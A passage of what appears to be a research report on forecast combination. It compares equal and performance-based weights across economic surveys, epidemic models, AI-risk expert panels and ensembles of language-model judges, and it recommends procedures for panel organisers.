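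The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has both features that favour equal weights. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, compared the errors of 1,229 pairs of its members who had forecast economic output. The errors were negatively correlated in only one pair, and most of the correlations were strongly positive. Paired forecasters also tended to have similar error variances, perhaps because poor forecasters stop taking part.

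Elliott then formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters. He estimated weights from the first two-thirds of the periods each group's members had in common and tested them on the rest. Equal weights did better than estimated weights in 64% of the groups. The 2025 paper required more than 40 common periods instead of at least 15, and equal weights did better in about half of its 6,648 groups. The two results are consistent, because estimated weights should improve with longer records, but the studies also covered different years. The groups overlap heavily, so each test has far fewer independent results than groups.

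### When everyone uses the same information

Shared information causes another problem that performance weights cannot fix. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, considers forecasters who each combine public information with their own private information. Averaging their forecasts counts the public information once for every forecaster, which gives it too much influence.

Suppose ten forecasters each see the same public estimate and one private estimate. All eleven estimates are independent and have an error variance of 1. Each forecaster averages their two estimates, which gives a squared error of 0.5. By Wallis's formulas, the average of the ten forecasts has a squared error of 0.275. Someone who saw all eleven estimates could reduce this to 0.091.

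Since the ten forecasters are equally good, equal weights are the best available, yet they leave the squared error three times as high as it could be. An analyst who knew the public estimate could reduce the squared error to 0.091 by multiplying the average forecast by 1.82 and subtracting 0.82 times the public estimate. That correction would help far more than any reweighting in the earlier examples. But analysts rarely know what experts would have said on public information alone. Wallis describes an attempt by Christopher Crowe to approximate the correction for growth forecasts in 38 countries, using past revisions to the average forecast. His method would have reduced the typical error in 2007 and 2008 by about 5%.

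### Breaks, screening and weak tests

Estimation error is only part of the explanation. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) point out in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that weights learned from old data can be wrong after the economy changes. They also suspect publication bias, since researchers have little reason to draw attention to the simple average when it does badly.

Their most useful point for expert panels is that the simple average looks robust because poor forecasts have usually been screened out first. Economists usually remove poor forecasting models before comparing ways to combine the rest, and professional forecasters do some screening of their own before submitting anything. In the paper's simulations, adding poor or redundant forecasts could make the simple average much worse. Most expert panels have had no such screening for calibration, and most of the experts on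 Cooke's panels would have failed it.

Qian and colleagues also distinguish between matching the best individual forecaster and finding the best combination. Matching the best individual takes much less data, and it is enough when that person is about as good as any combination could be. In other cases, the best combination is clearly better than everyone in it. The smaller data requirement gives some support to the Classical Model's practice of choosing one or two experts, but only on panels where one expert knows nearly everything the others know.

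Turnover among forecasters also makes estimated weights less reliable. According to *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), institutions that run forecasting surveys usually average whatever forecasts they receive. Most methods for estimating weights assume a fixed group of forecasters, so they become unstable when people join, leave or skip a round.

Part of the reason may be that tests often fail to detect the advantage of estimated weights. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two forecasting models for which the ideal weights were 0.25 and 0.75. They used half of each sample to estimate the weights and the other half to compare them with equal weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test detected the advantage of the estimated weights less than half the time, whether the forecasts were single numbers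 or full distributions.

Failing to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two schemes are equally good, as it was in the early tests of the Classical Model. It does suggest that the difference is small compared with the ordinary variation in outcomes, and a client may not care about a difference that takes 1,000 forecasts to notice. Frazier and colleagues solve the problem by fitting the forecasting models and the weights together in one step, which analysts can do with statistical models but not with people.

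A long record can also be used to correct the combined forecast. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the errors of the combined airline forecast tended to persist from one month to the next. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging had produced. On the US survey, a similar correction made estimated weights competitive with equal ones, though the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts a year ahead. An expert panel that meets only once can't use this correction because it has no previous error.

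### Choosing people instead of weighting them

A simpler way to use a track record is to choose the better forecasters and average them equally. In 2014, the psychologists Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick called such a group a "select crowd". They ranked people by their recent accuracy and averaged the top five or so, which worked well across a wide range of simulated and real data. The analyst still has to decide whom to include, but not how much better one member is than another. A small crowd can be enough, since in one study Clemen cites, most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three forecasters.

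Elliott tested a similar method on the groups of three from the US survey. The method tries every subset of at least two forecasters and keeps the one whose average forecast had the lowest past error.

| Method | Share of groups in which it was best | Share in which it was worst |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all three | 45% | 29% |
| Best subset, weighted equally | 27% | 12% |
| Estimated weights | 28% | 59% |

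Choosing a subset was rarely the best or the worst method, so it may suit a cautious client. How well it does depends on how closely the forecasters' errors are related. In one of Elliott and Liao's simulations, two of eight forecasters have independent errors and the other six are nearly copies of one another. With 100 past forecasts, the chosen subset has a squared error of 1.53, compared with 1.61 for estimated weights and 1.74 for equal weights. When seven of the eight have independent errors, equal weights have the lowest error, at 1.16, compared with 1.21 for the subset.

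Forecasters can be chosen for how much they improve the crowd's forecasts as well as for their own accuracy. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, describe the contribution weights that David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed in 2015. A forecaster's contribution is how much the crowd's past forecasts improved because that person was in it. The analyst drops anyone with a negative contribution and weights the rest equally or by contribution. Unlike the Classical Model's weights, these depend on how a person's forecasts relate to everyone else's. Someone who is fairly accurate but always agrees with the others contributes little, while a less accurate forecaster whose errors offset theirs may contribute a lot.

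Budescu and Chen tested the method on more than 1,200 people forecasting nearly 200 current events, and it beat both unweighted averages and weights based on individual accuracy. A panel with ten seeds provides far less evidence. A person's contribution also depends on who else is in the crowd, so the analyst would have to recalculate it for a new panel.

The Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, went further by putting roughly the top 2% of its forecasters into teams of "superforecasters" each year. They remained highly accurate over hundreds of later questions, whereas some would have fallen back if luck had put them at the top. This is good evidence that skill at such questions lasts. But working with other strong forecasters probably helped too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Su and colleagues cite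 later work by Pavel Atanasov and others that improved tournament forecasts by weighting people on both their past accuracy and how often they updated their forecast for the current question.

Smaller studies of people have found less benefit from weighting. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming and colleagues, 2020) applied the Classical Model's weights to an ecology panel whose members had discussed and revised their answers. The weights could improve the pooled judgments, but the researchers stressed that nobody could count on this in advance. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea and colleagues, 2021) tested weights that need no seed questions, based on signs such as the quality of people's reasoning or their willingness to change their minds. Most of the methods beat the simple average on three datasets, but they performed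 similarly to one another.

Su and colleagues propose using the current forecasts as well as past ones. Their method chooses weights w₁, w₂ and so on to minimise, in its simplest form,

the sum of wᵢ² × (forecast i − average forecast)² + λ × (distance from weights based on past performance)

The method gives less weight to people far from the consensus, unless their records are good enough to offset this. The setting λ determines how much those records count. The method beat the standard alternatives on forecasts of Walmart's sales and on the US survey. Its theoretical guarantee is only that, with a large crowd, its error shrinks as fast as the simple average's.

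The penalty for disagreement would be risky on a small expert panel. In the hypothetical infections panel, it would count against Expert C even if C were the only one who understood the pathogen.

### Epidemic models

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams, so its analysts soon had far more scored forecasts than any expert panel. Evan Ray and colleagues used them in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States* (2023) and recommended an unweighted median of the teams' forecasts as a good general choice. Some models occasionally produced forecasts far from the reported data. Even with so many scores, past performance was an unreliable basis for weights, because a team that did well in one period often did not in the next. Weighting by past performance could still help when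 some teams had a stable record of doing well.

In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) combined the Hub's models with human judgment. In six monthly surveys in the first half of 2021, they asked members of two forecasting websites to predict national cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. The surveys covered 12 targets, with forecasts from 46 models and nearly 400 people. For each survey, they chose the weights that would have scored best on earlier surveys, using a measure close to the continuous ranked probability score.

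For cases, performance weights and equal weights did about equally well under one way of handling missing forecasts. For deaths, the winner depended on which way the researchers chose:

| Ensemble forecasting deaths | Only those who answered the current survey | Anyone who had ever answered, with gaps filled from others' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Models only | Performance weights better | Equal weights better |
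| People only | Equal weights better | Performance weights better |
| Models and people | Similar | Performance weights better |

McAndrew and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two schemes is "still unclear". Their data could hardly have settled it, because even the last survey had at most ten earlier results for setting dozens of weights, and the average person had missed 71% of the forecasts.

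### What separates these fields from expert panels

| Field | Differences in skill | Scored questions per forecaster | Stability | What analysts usually pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic surveys | Small | Often dozens | People come and go, and the economy changes | Single numbers |
| Forecasting tournaments | Large | Dozens to hundreds | Fairly high | Probabilities of events |
| COVID-19 models | Vary over time | Many, but closely related | Low | Full distributions |
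| Classical Model panels | Large, especially in calibration | About ten | Seeds and targets in one sitting | Full distributions |

Expert panels have the fewest scored questions of the fields on this list, and on that count alone they are the worst place to use performance weights. But their members differ a lot, and little time passes between the seed and target questions. Under the break-even formula, ten questions are enough to justify performance weights for two independent experts if one has an error variance at least 1.8 times the other's. Many panels probably contain pairs like that, but the formula is for moderate weights, inversely proportional to past squared errors, and doesn't justify giving all the weight to the expert with the best past score.

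The most important difference may be whether analysts pool full distributions or single numbers. Suppose the forecasters with error variances of 1 and 2 each state a full distribution, and both describe their own uncertainty correctly. The equal-weighted linear pool has an average variance of 2.25, made up of 1.5 from the forecasters' own distributions and 0.75 from their disagreement. But the average squared error of the pool's mean is only 0.75. The pool is much too wide, so an analyst could improve it just by narrowing it, without knowing who the better forecaster is. Analysts can't improve a pool of single numbers this way because it has no width to narrow.

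If both forecasters are overconfident and give ranges half as wide as they should, the pool's variance falls to 1.125. This is still more than its actual squared error of 0.75, because their disagreement more than makes up for their overconfidence. If they also share an error with a variance of 1, the pool's variance is about 1.4 and its actual squared error is 1.75, so the pool is too narrow. Whether an equal-weighted pool is too wide therefore depends on how overconfident the experts are and how much of their error they share.

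The evidence from economics is therefore a better guide to a panel's medians than to its ranges. It gives an analyst good reason to keep several experts in the pool when estimating medians, and to expect little from fine adjustments to their weights. It is little help with ranges because it comes from averages of single numbers, which leave out the calibration differences that the Classical Model was designed to detect.

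## Which weights should a panel on AI risk use?

Some panels on AI risk ask for a single probability, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Others ask for ranges for quantities, such as the number of ransomware attacks in a year. Performance weights are much more likely to help with the ranges than with the single probability. The main panels so far haven't used them for either.

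### How current panels pool their answers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI and other sources of risk. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecast of each group. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

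The institute did score the participants. Nobody could wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions about years after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will answer. Hadshar shows how the medians change if only the top-scoring fifth of each group counts:

| AI extinction risk by 2100 | Whole group | Top-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|
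| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% (5 people) |

This is the closest any of these panels has come to performance weighting, and it cuts the experts' estimate by a factor of more than 12. But the score measures how well people know their colleagues' opinions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated the others' long-range forecasts. They would have lost points for that whether or not they were right about AI. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that many of them already knew each other's views. The institute kept the unweighted medians as its headline results, which seems right.

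Its newer panel also reports medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. For example, the median expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030.

The non-profit SaferAI has run panels on AI misuse. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal gang would be to succeed in creating malware with help from a language model. The experts were told which hacking exercise was the hardest the model could solve, and that the gang's chance without a model was 25%. The researchers dropped two experts, in effect giving them zero weight, because they had misread the question and not because of their accuracy. The researchers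 then averaged the remaining answers equally.

The pilot also shows how few separate opinions a small panel may contain. The experts discussed the exercises in two groups. For the fourth of the five exercises, the three remaining members of one group settled on 60%, 55% and 60%, and the two in the other group both settled on 33%. The average of the five answers is 48%. It would have been about 43% if the more sceptical group had had three members and the other group had had two.

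For SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated the parts of a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, including the number of attackers, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. Their answers were combined in an equal-weighted linear pool. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and uses that person's answers for that whole run. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the same procedure. It includes calibration exercises to help experts practise, but the results don't affect the weights.

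These choices may spread, because cyber offence is one of the most developed areas of quantitative AI risk modelling, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

### Ten experts, one of them worried

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Nine of them say 0.1% and one says 10%.

| Way of pooling | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.16% |
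| Equal-weighted average | 1.09% |
| Weighted average, 60% on the worried expert | 6.04% |
| Weighted average, nothing on the worried expert | 0.1% |

To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each of the ten probabilities p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability.

The worried expert has a tenth of the weight in the equal-weighted average but contributes 92% of the total. Moving weight among the other nine doesn't change the average. The effect of performance weighting on a panel like this therefore depends on how much weight that one expert gets. Seed questions that are a poor test of the expert's view of catastrophe could still multiply the answer by six or divide it by eleven.

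Real disagreements can be wider. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

If a regulator thinks each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the average of their answers, 1.09%, and that is the number to use in calculating expected harm. The median describes the typical expert. It would still be 0.1% if four of the ten said 10%, although the average would then be about 4%. Organisers often choose the median because one extreme answer can't move it, but on a question about rare disasters the high answers may be the ones that matter. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, by the research group AI Impacts, considers the same choice for surveys about when advanced AI will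 arrive. It reports that switching to the median has a large effect on the pooled forecast, and rates confidence that the switch is an improvement as "very low".

A single very low answer can sharply reduce the geometric mean of odds, whereas the average is more sensitive to very high answers. If one of the nine experts changed 0.1% to one in a billion, the pooled figure would fall from 0.16% to 0.04%, and an answer of zero would reduce it to zero.

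### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

If people who forecast the near future well also tended to agree about AI risk, there would be a case for giving them more weight. The best test so far is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by then with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

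If the comparison included all 169 participants, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been statistically significant, so a strong link between accuracy and views of AI risk is unlikely. The comparison could have missed a moderate link, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of accuracy. The questions covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the comparison doesn't test whether accuracy *about AI* is correlated with a particular view of AI risk.

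On the AI questions alone, both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
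| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Suppose an analyst treated each group as one forecaster and weighted it by the probability it gave to these outcomes. If the four questions were independent, the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', and the experts would get 98% of the weight. But all four outcomes happened largely because AI improved faster than people expected. If they count as one question, the ratio is about 3 and the experts get 74% of the weight. Averaging the two groups' median forecasts of extinction risk with these weights would give about 3.0% and 2.3%, respectively, compared with 1.7% for equal weights.

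Weighting experts by their accuracy on seed questions about AI progress would raise the pooled risk estimate, weighting them by reciprocal scores would lower it, and weighting them by accuracy on all the resolved questions would not shift it in any particular direction. An organiser who chose the weighting method after seeing the forecasts could therefore largely determine the result.

I would also be wrong to assume that someone who foresaw fast progress is right about the danger.

 

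Predicting AI progress and judging its consequences are separate skills. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and still six times as high after it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what advanced AI would do, and benchmark questions don't test judgments about that.

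Karger and colleagues found that people with strong concerns about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. If both sides give the same answers to seed questions, we can't use those answers to tell who is right.

### Which seeds could an AI panel use?

In the tournament, 22% of the questions had resolved after about three years. At that rate, an organiser who wanted ten resolved questions would have to ask about 45 and then wait. Seeds whose answers already exist, or will appear within weeks, avoid most of the wait. AI offers several kinds:

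| Seed | Wait for an answer | What the answers share | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Days to months | The pace of AI progress | Judging technical progress |
| Release dates | Months | Competition and company schedules | Knowing the companies |
| Incident counts | Months to a year | Surges in attacks and changes in reporting | Judging harm in the world |
| Computing power | Months to a year | Investment and chip supply | Extending trends |

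Benchmark scores are the easiest seeds to collect, but they become outdated quickly. Murray and colleagues' larger study reports that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, in May 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% the following year. How accurately an expert estimated the first figure may not be much of a guide to their judgment of systems two generations later. The scores are also closely related. By Calleo's approximation, ten seeds with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

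Release dates have a different problem, because an expert who works at an AI company may already know them. That expert would earn extra weight for having inside information, and the company may have an interest in the panel's conclusion.

Incident counts are closest to what misuse panels want to know, but attackers reveal little and victims often don't report incidents. Murray and colleagues also found that sources could give widely different values for the same statistic. A usable seed question therefore has to specify the source, such as by asking how many ransomware attacks a particular agency will report for the last quarter. Computing power changes more steadily, so questions about it stay relevant for longer, but someone can do well on them just by extrapolating the trend.

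Many short-run questions have this weakness. Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this happened because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. People score well on seed questions like these by expecting nothing unusual, which is poor preparation for judging a catastrophe.

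Questions about rare events don't solve the problem, because they take too long to separate the experts. Suppose one expert gives 10% to each of a series of independent disasters and another gives 0.1%. We could reject the first expert's figure at the 5% level only after 29 disasters in a row had failed to happen. If the first expert had said 1%, it would take about 300.

For misuse panels, uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help, could provide better seed questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes registering predictions of their results in advance to check its risk models, and the same predictions could be used to score individual experts. But the studies are expensive, they cover only existing AI systems, and nobody can run a realistic one on a government's elite hackers.

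### The case for each scheme

For a single probability of an unprecedented event, equal weights have the advantage of stability. If accuracy on the seed questions is unrelated to experts' views on the risk, performance weights make the pooled estimate more erratic without improving it. In the ten-expert example, giving all the weight to the top scorer on the seed questions would produce 0.1% nine times out of ten and 10% the other time. The average over many such panels is 1.09%, the same as with equal weights, but a client sees the result of only one panel.

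Equal weights also spare the organiser an argument about which seeds are fair. They aren't neutral, however, because the average depends on how many people with each view are invited. Replacing one of the nine calm experts with a second worried one would raise the average from 1.09% to 2.08%. In the discussion below the tournament's announcement, readers point out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and no weighting formula can supply the judgments of people who never took part.

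One expert can easily raise the equal-weighted average by exaggerating. If the worried expert said 50% instead of 10%, the average would rise to 5.09%, while a calm expert who changed 0.1% to zero would lower it by only 0.01 percentage points. The median is less sensitive to this kind of exaggeration, but it also fails to reflect the views of a sincere minority.

Performance weights make more sense for the quantities in misuse models. Experts in SaferAI's larger study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Analysts can also find similar seed questions for quantities, and the lasting differences between experts seem to be mainly in whether their ranges are wide enough. One expert in the study gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability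 on one part of the model. Under equal weights, each has a ninth of the influence. A good facilitator might catch such slips during discussion, but a test would give a second chance to notice an expert who is struggling.

Scoring gives experts a reason to think carefully about their ranges, but it may also discourage some from taking part. SaferAI already had trouble recruiting, and 34 of the 43 people it approached did not take part. Someone with an agenda could work hard on the seed questions to gain influence over target questions whose answers nobody can check. If an AI company's staff write the seed questions for a panel on its model, outsiders will have good reason to distrust the weights, even if the scores are accurate.

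### A procedure for organisers

An organiser should stay with equal weights if the target is a single probability of something unprecedented, such as extinction, if the panel has fewer than about 20 seed questions, or if nearly all of its seed questions depend on the pace of AI progress. The figure of 20 is a judgment rather than a result, and it allows for some of the questions being related.

Moderate performance weights are reasonable if the targets are quantities with ranges, the seed questions come from several sources with different causes, and a reviewer outside the team agrees that they test relevant knowledge. One sensible version leaves out the optimised cut-off, averages each performance weight with the equal weight, and caps each expert's share at 25% on a panel of ten. If someone applied this version to the ten-expert example anyway, the worried expert would have between 5% and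 25% of the weight, and the pooled probability would be between 0.6% and 2.6%. With unrestricted performance weights, the pooled probability could range from 0.1% to 10%. Nobody has tested this combination on an AI panel, so the organiser should always publish the equal-weighted result beside the performance-weighted one.

Before anyone sees an answer, the organiser should fix:

1. The wording of every question, and whether experts answer in percentages or odds.
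2. The rule for inviting experts, and the grounds for excluding one later.
3. The seeds, the source that will settle each one, and which seeds share a cause.
4. The scoring rule, the mixture and the cap, and whether the headline figure is an average or a median.
5. What happens if too few seeds resolve, which should normally be a return to equal weights.

The wording of a question can affect a panel's estimate more than the weights given to its experts. According to the discussion of the tournament's announcement, members of the public estimated extinction risks six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it.

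Wording also caused trouble in the longitudinal panel. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, but it reported the answers as the probabilities of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) pointed out the mistake. The institute corrected its report and noted the correction in updates to *Introducing LEAP*. Critics could find the mistake because the institute had published the exact question.

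SaferAI's experts chose their own confidence level for each range, which may reduce overconfidence but makes scoring harder. A panel that plans to use performance weights should ask for the same 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on both seed and target questions. Experts should also answer the seed questions individually, before any discussion, or their scores will partly reflect which group they were in.

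Afterwards, the organiser should publish the seeds and their answers, every expert's anonymous estimates and scores, the final weights, and how many people declined or dropped out. SaferAI's pilot published all its individual estimates, so readers can see the split between the two groups. The report should also give the pooled result with each expert left out in turn, because a client needs to know how much the result depends on one expert more than they need any pooled figure. In the ten-expert example, leaving out the worried expert cuts the average from 1.09% to 0.1%.

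The longitudinal panel is well suited to testing whether performance weights help on AI questions. Its surveys already include questions that could serve as seeds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers company valuations, hiring and the building of large data centres. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds questions on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and for the first time repeats a question from the panel's first survey in 2025. The institute could set weights from the early surveys, freeze them, and compare the weighted and unweighted forecasts on questions that resolve later. Because the panel has hundreds of members, the institute could give more weight to the best fifth, about 68 people, without relying on any one of them. The test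 would provide little evidence about forecasts of extinction, but it would show whether skill at forecasting AI lasts from one year to the next.

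## Which weights should an ensemble of AI evaluators use?

Developers often have language models grade the outputs of other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. A model judge may pick the better of two answers, score a summary from 1 to 5, or give a probability that an answer is correct. Any single judge makes mistakes, so developers combine several into a panel, sometimes called a jury. Most panels use a majority vote or a plain average, according to Ahn (2026) in *AGORA*. The verdicts can also become training data for the next model, so a panel's errors may spread.

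Weighting AI evaluators is much like weighting human experts. Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Test-time collective prediction*, compare Cooke's seed questions to the labelled samples that machine learning researchers hold back to check a model. But models don't get tired, so an analyst can ask them hundreds of seed questions instead of ten. Models are also replaced every few months, and weights learned for one version may not suit the next. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much any weighting can help.

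Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and another 85%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 350 labelled items, compared with about 680 if the errors were independent. Correlated errors thus make it easier to identify the better judge, but they also reduce the gain from combining the two.

### A test with seven models

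Zheng and Zhang (2026) ran the test closest to this report's question in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. Their models answered multiple-choice exam questions and gave a probability for each option, so they acted as experts rather than graders, but the pooling problem is the same. One panel had three strong models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4). Another panel added four models of varying quality from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba. Within each subject, 20% of the questions served as seeds and 80% as targets, and the researchers averaged the results over five random splits.

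The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer), so lower is better. A confident error is a wrong answer assigned a probability above 70%.

| Method | Accuracy, three models | Accuracy, seven models | Log loss, seven models | Confident errors, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
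| Best single model (Claude) | 87.8% | 88.0% | 0.60 | 3.3% |
| Majority vote | 87.0% | 84.2% | 0.65 | 5.0% |
| Equal weights | 86.0% | 83.8% | 0.64 | 1.8% |
| Weights from accuracy | 86.5% | 85.3% | 0.61 | 1.8% |
| Weights from log scores, one per model | 86.9% | 87.0% | 0.58 | 1.8% |
| Weights from log scores, one per model and subject | 88.0% | 87.8% | 0.56 | 1.8% |

The last row shows the method Zheng and Zhang call "Cooke weighting". It beat equal weights by 2 points with three similar models and by 4 points with seven mixed ones, the weakest of which got only 62% of the questions right. Most of the 4 points came from giving each model a single weight, and separate weights for each subject added 0.8 points.

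However, the weighted pool only matched Claude alone, which costs much less to run than seven models. On the easier MMLU, the weighted pool of seven scored 94.3%, slightly above the best single model (93.6%), while the equally weighted pool scored 92.1%. With three models, all the combining methods scored within half a point of each other on MMLU, with majority vote narrowly ahead.

The pool's probabilities were better than Claude's by log loss, and it made about half as many confident errors, partly because it was rarely confident. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 17 points on average. A pool that is right 88% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 12 points on average, so it must often have been underconfident. Underconfidence is the usual problem with linear pools of reasonably calibrated experts, and an analyst with a few hundred labels can correct it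 by recalibrating the pooled probabilities.

### These are not the Classical Model's weights

Despite the name, Cooke weighting here has no p-value, information score or cut-off. If S is a model's average log score on the seeds (its log loss with the sign reversed), then

weight = e^S / (sum of e^S over all the models)

A gap of 0.3 between two models' average log scores gives a weight ratio of e^0.3, or about 1.35. If the formula used the total score over 50 seed questions instead of the average, the same gap would give a ratio of about three million. The Classical Model's p-values behave more like the total than the average.

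The published scores imply that Claude had about 24% of the weight on the seven-model panel and the weakest model about 8%. That amounts to roughly 6.1 effective experts out of seven, though the weights within individual subjects were probably a little less even. The result therefore supports mild weights, like those that shrinkage or mixing with equal weights would produce, but it is not evidence for or against giving all the weight to one or two models.

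It also doesn't show that log scores are a better basis for weights than accuracy. The accuracy weights appear to use the same exponential formula, which turns the gap between 88% and 62% correct into a weight ratio of only e^0.26, or about 1.3, so they would have been close to equal whatever the results on the seeds.

### Faulty models and small seed sets

Zheng and Zhang also added artificial experts that gave random probabilities, assigned high confidence to a wrong answer, or always picked the same option. As the share of these experts grew, majority voting and equal weighting lost accuracy faster than the weighted methods.

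A harder test added five artificial experts to three real models. The artificial experts were reliable except in economics, where they were confidently wrong. Accuracy on the economics questions was 67% with equal weights, 85% with one weight per model and 89% with separate weights for each subject. When the artificial experts were instead good in one subject and unreliable in the others, overall accuracy was 92.6% with equal weights, 89.4% with one weight per model and 94.2% with separate weights for each subject.

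Scoring models on seed questions is a useful safeguard against a broken model. But these faults were designed to be the same on seed and target questions, which makes them easier to catch than most real faults.

Separate weights for each subject also need enough seed questions. On MMLU-Pro, they gave lower accuracy than a single weight per model with five seed questions per subject (85.9% against 86.5%), but higher accuracy with 50 (87.4% against 86.8%).

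### Weighted votes among model judges

Two studies from May 2026 compared weighted and unweighted votes on labels not used to set the weights. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on four datasets. In three of the datasets, the models judged how two short texts are related or which explanation fits a story, and each item had 100 human labels. In the fourth, RewardBench, they judged which of two responses is better. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used much larger panels, including many models trained specifically to score responses, and averaged results over 100 random half-and-half splits of the data.

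| Study and dataset | Judges | Equal votes | Votes weighted by accuracy | Best judge or judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% (one) |
| Kohli, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% (one) |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 91.2% (one) |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% (one) |
| Li, JudgeBench | 38 | 70.4% | 70.7% | 80.3% (three) |
| Li, RewardBench | 104 | 90.2% | 91.0% | 95.7% (three) |

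Weighting judges by accuracy gained between 0 and 0.8 points. The gain was small mostly because the judges' weights were so similar. On MNLI, the nine judges' accuracies ran from 64% to 72%. If each judge's weight is its accuracy, the four best judges have a total weight of 2.78 and the five worst have 3.30, so the weights can never overturn a 5–4 majority.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in theory, when there are two options and the judges' errors are independent, the best weight for each judge is the log odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% judge outvotes two 70% judges but not three. If all the judges are equally accurate, a plain majority vote is best.

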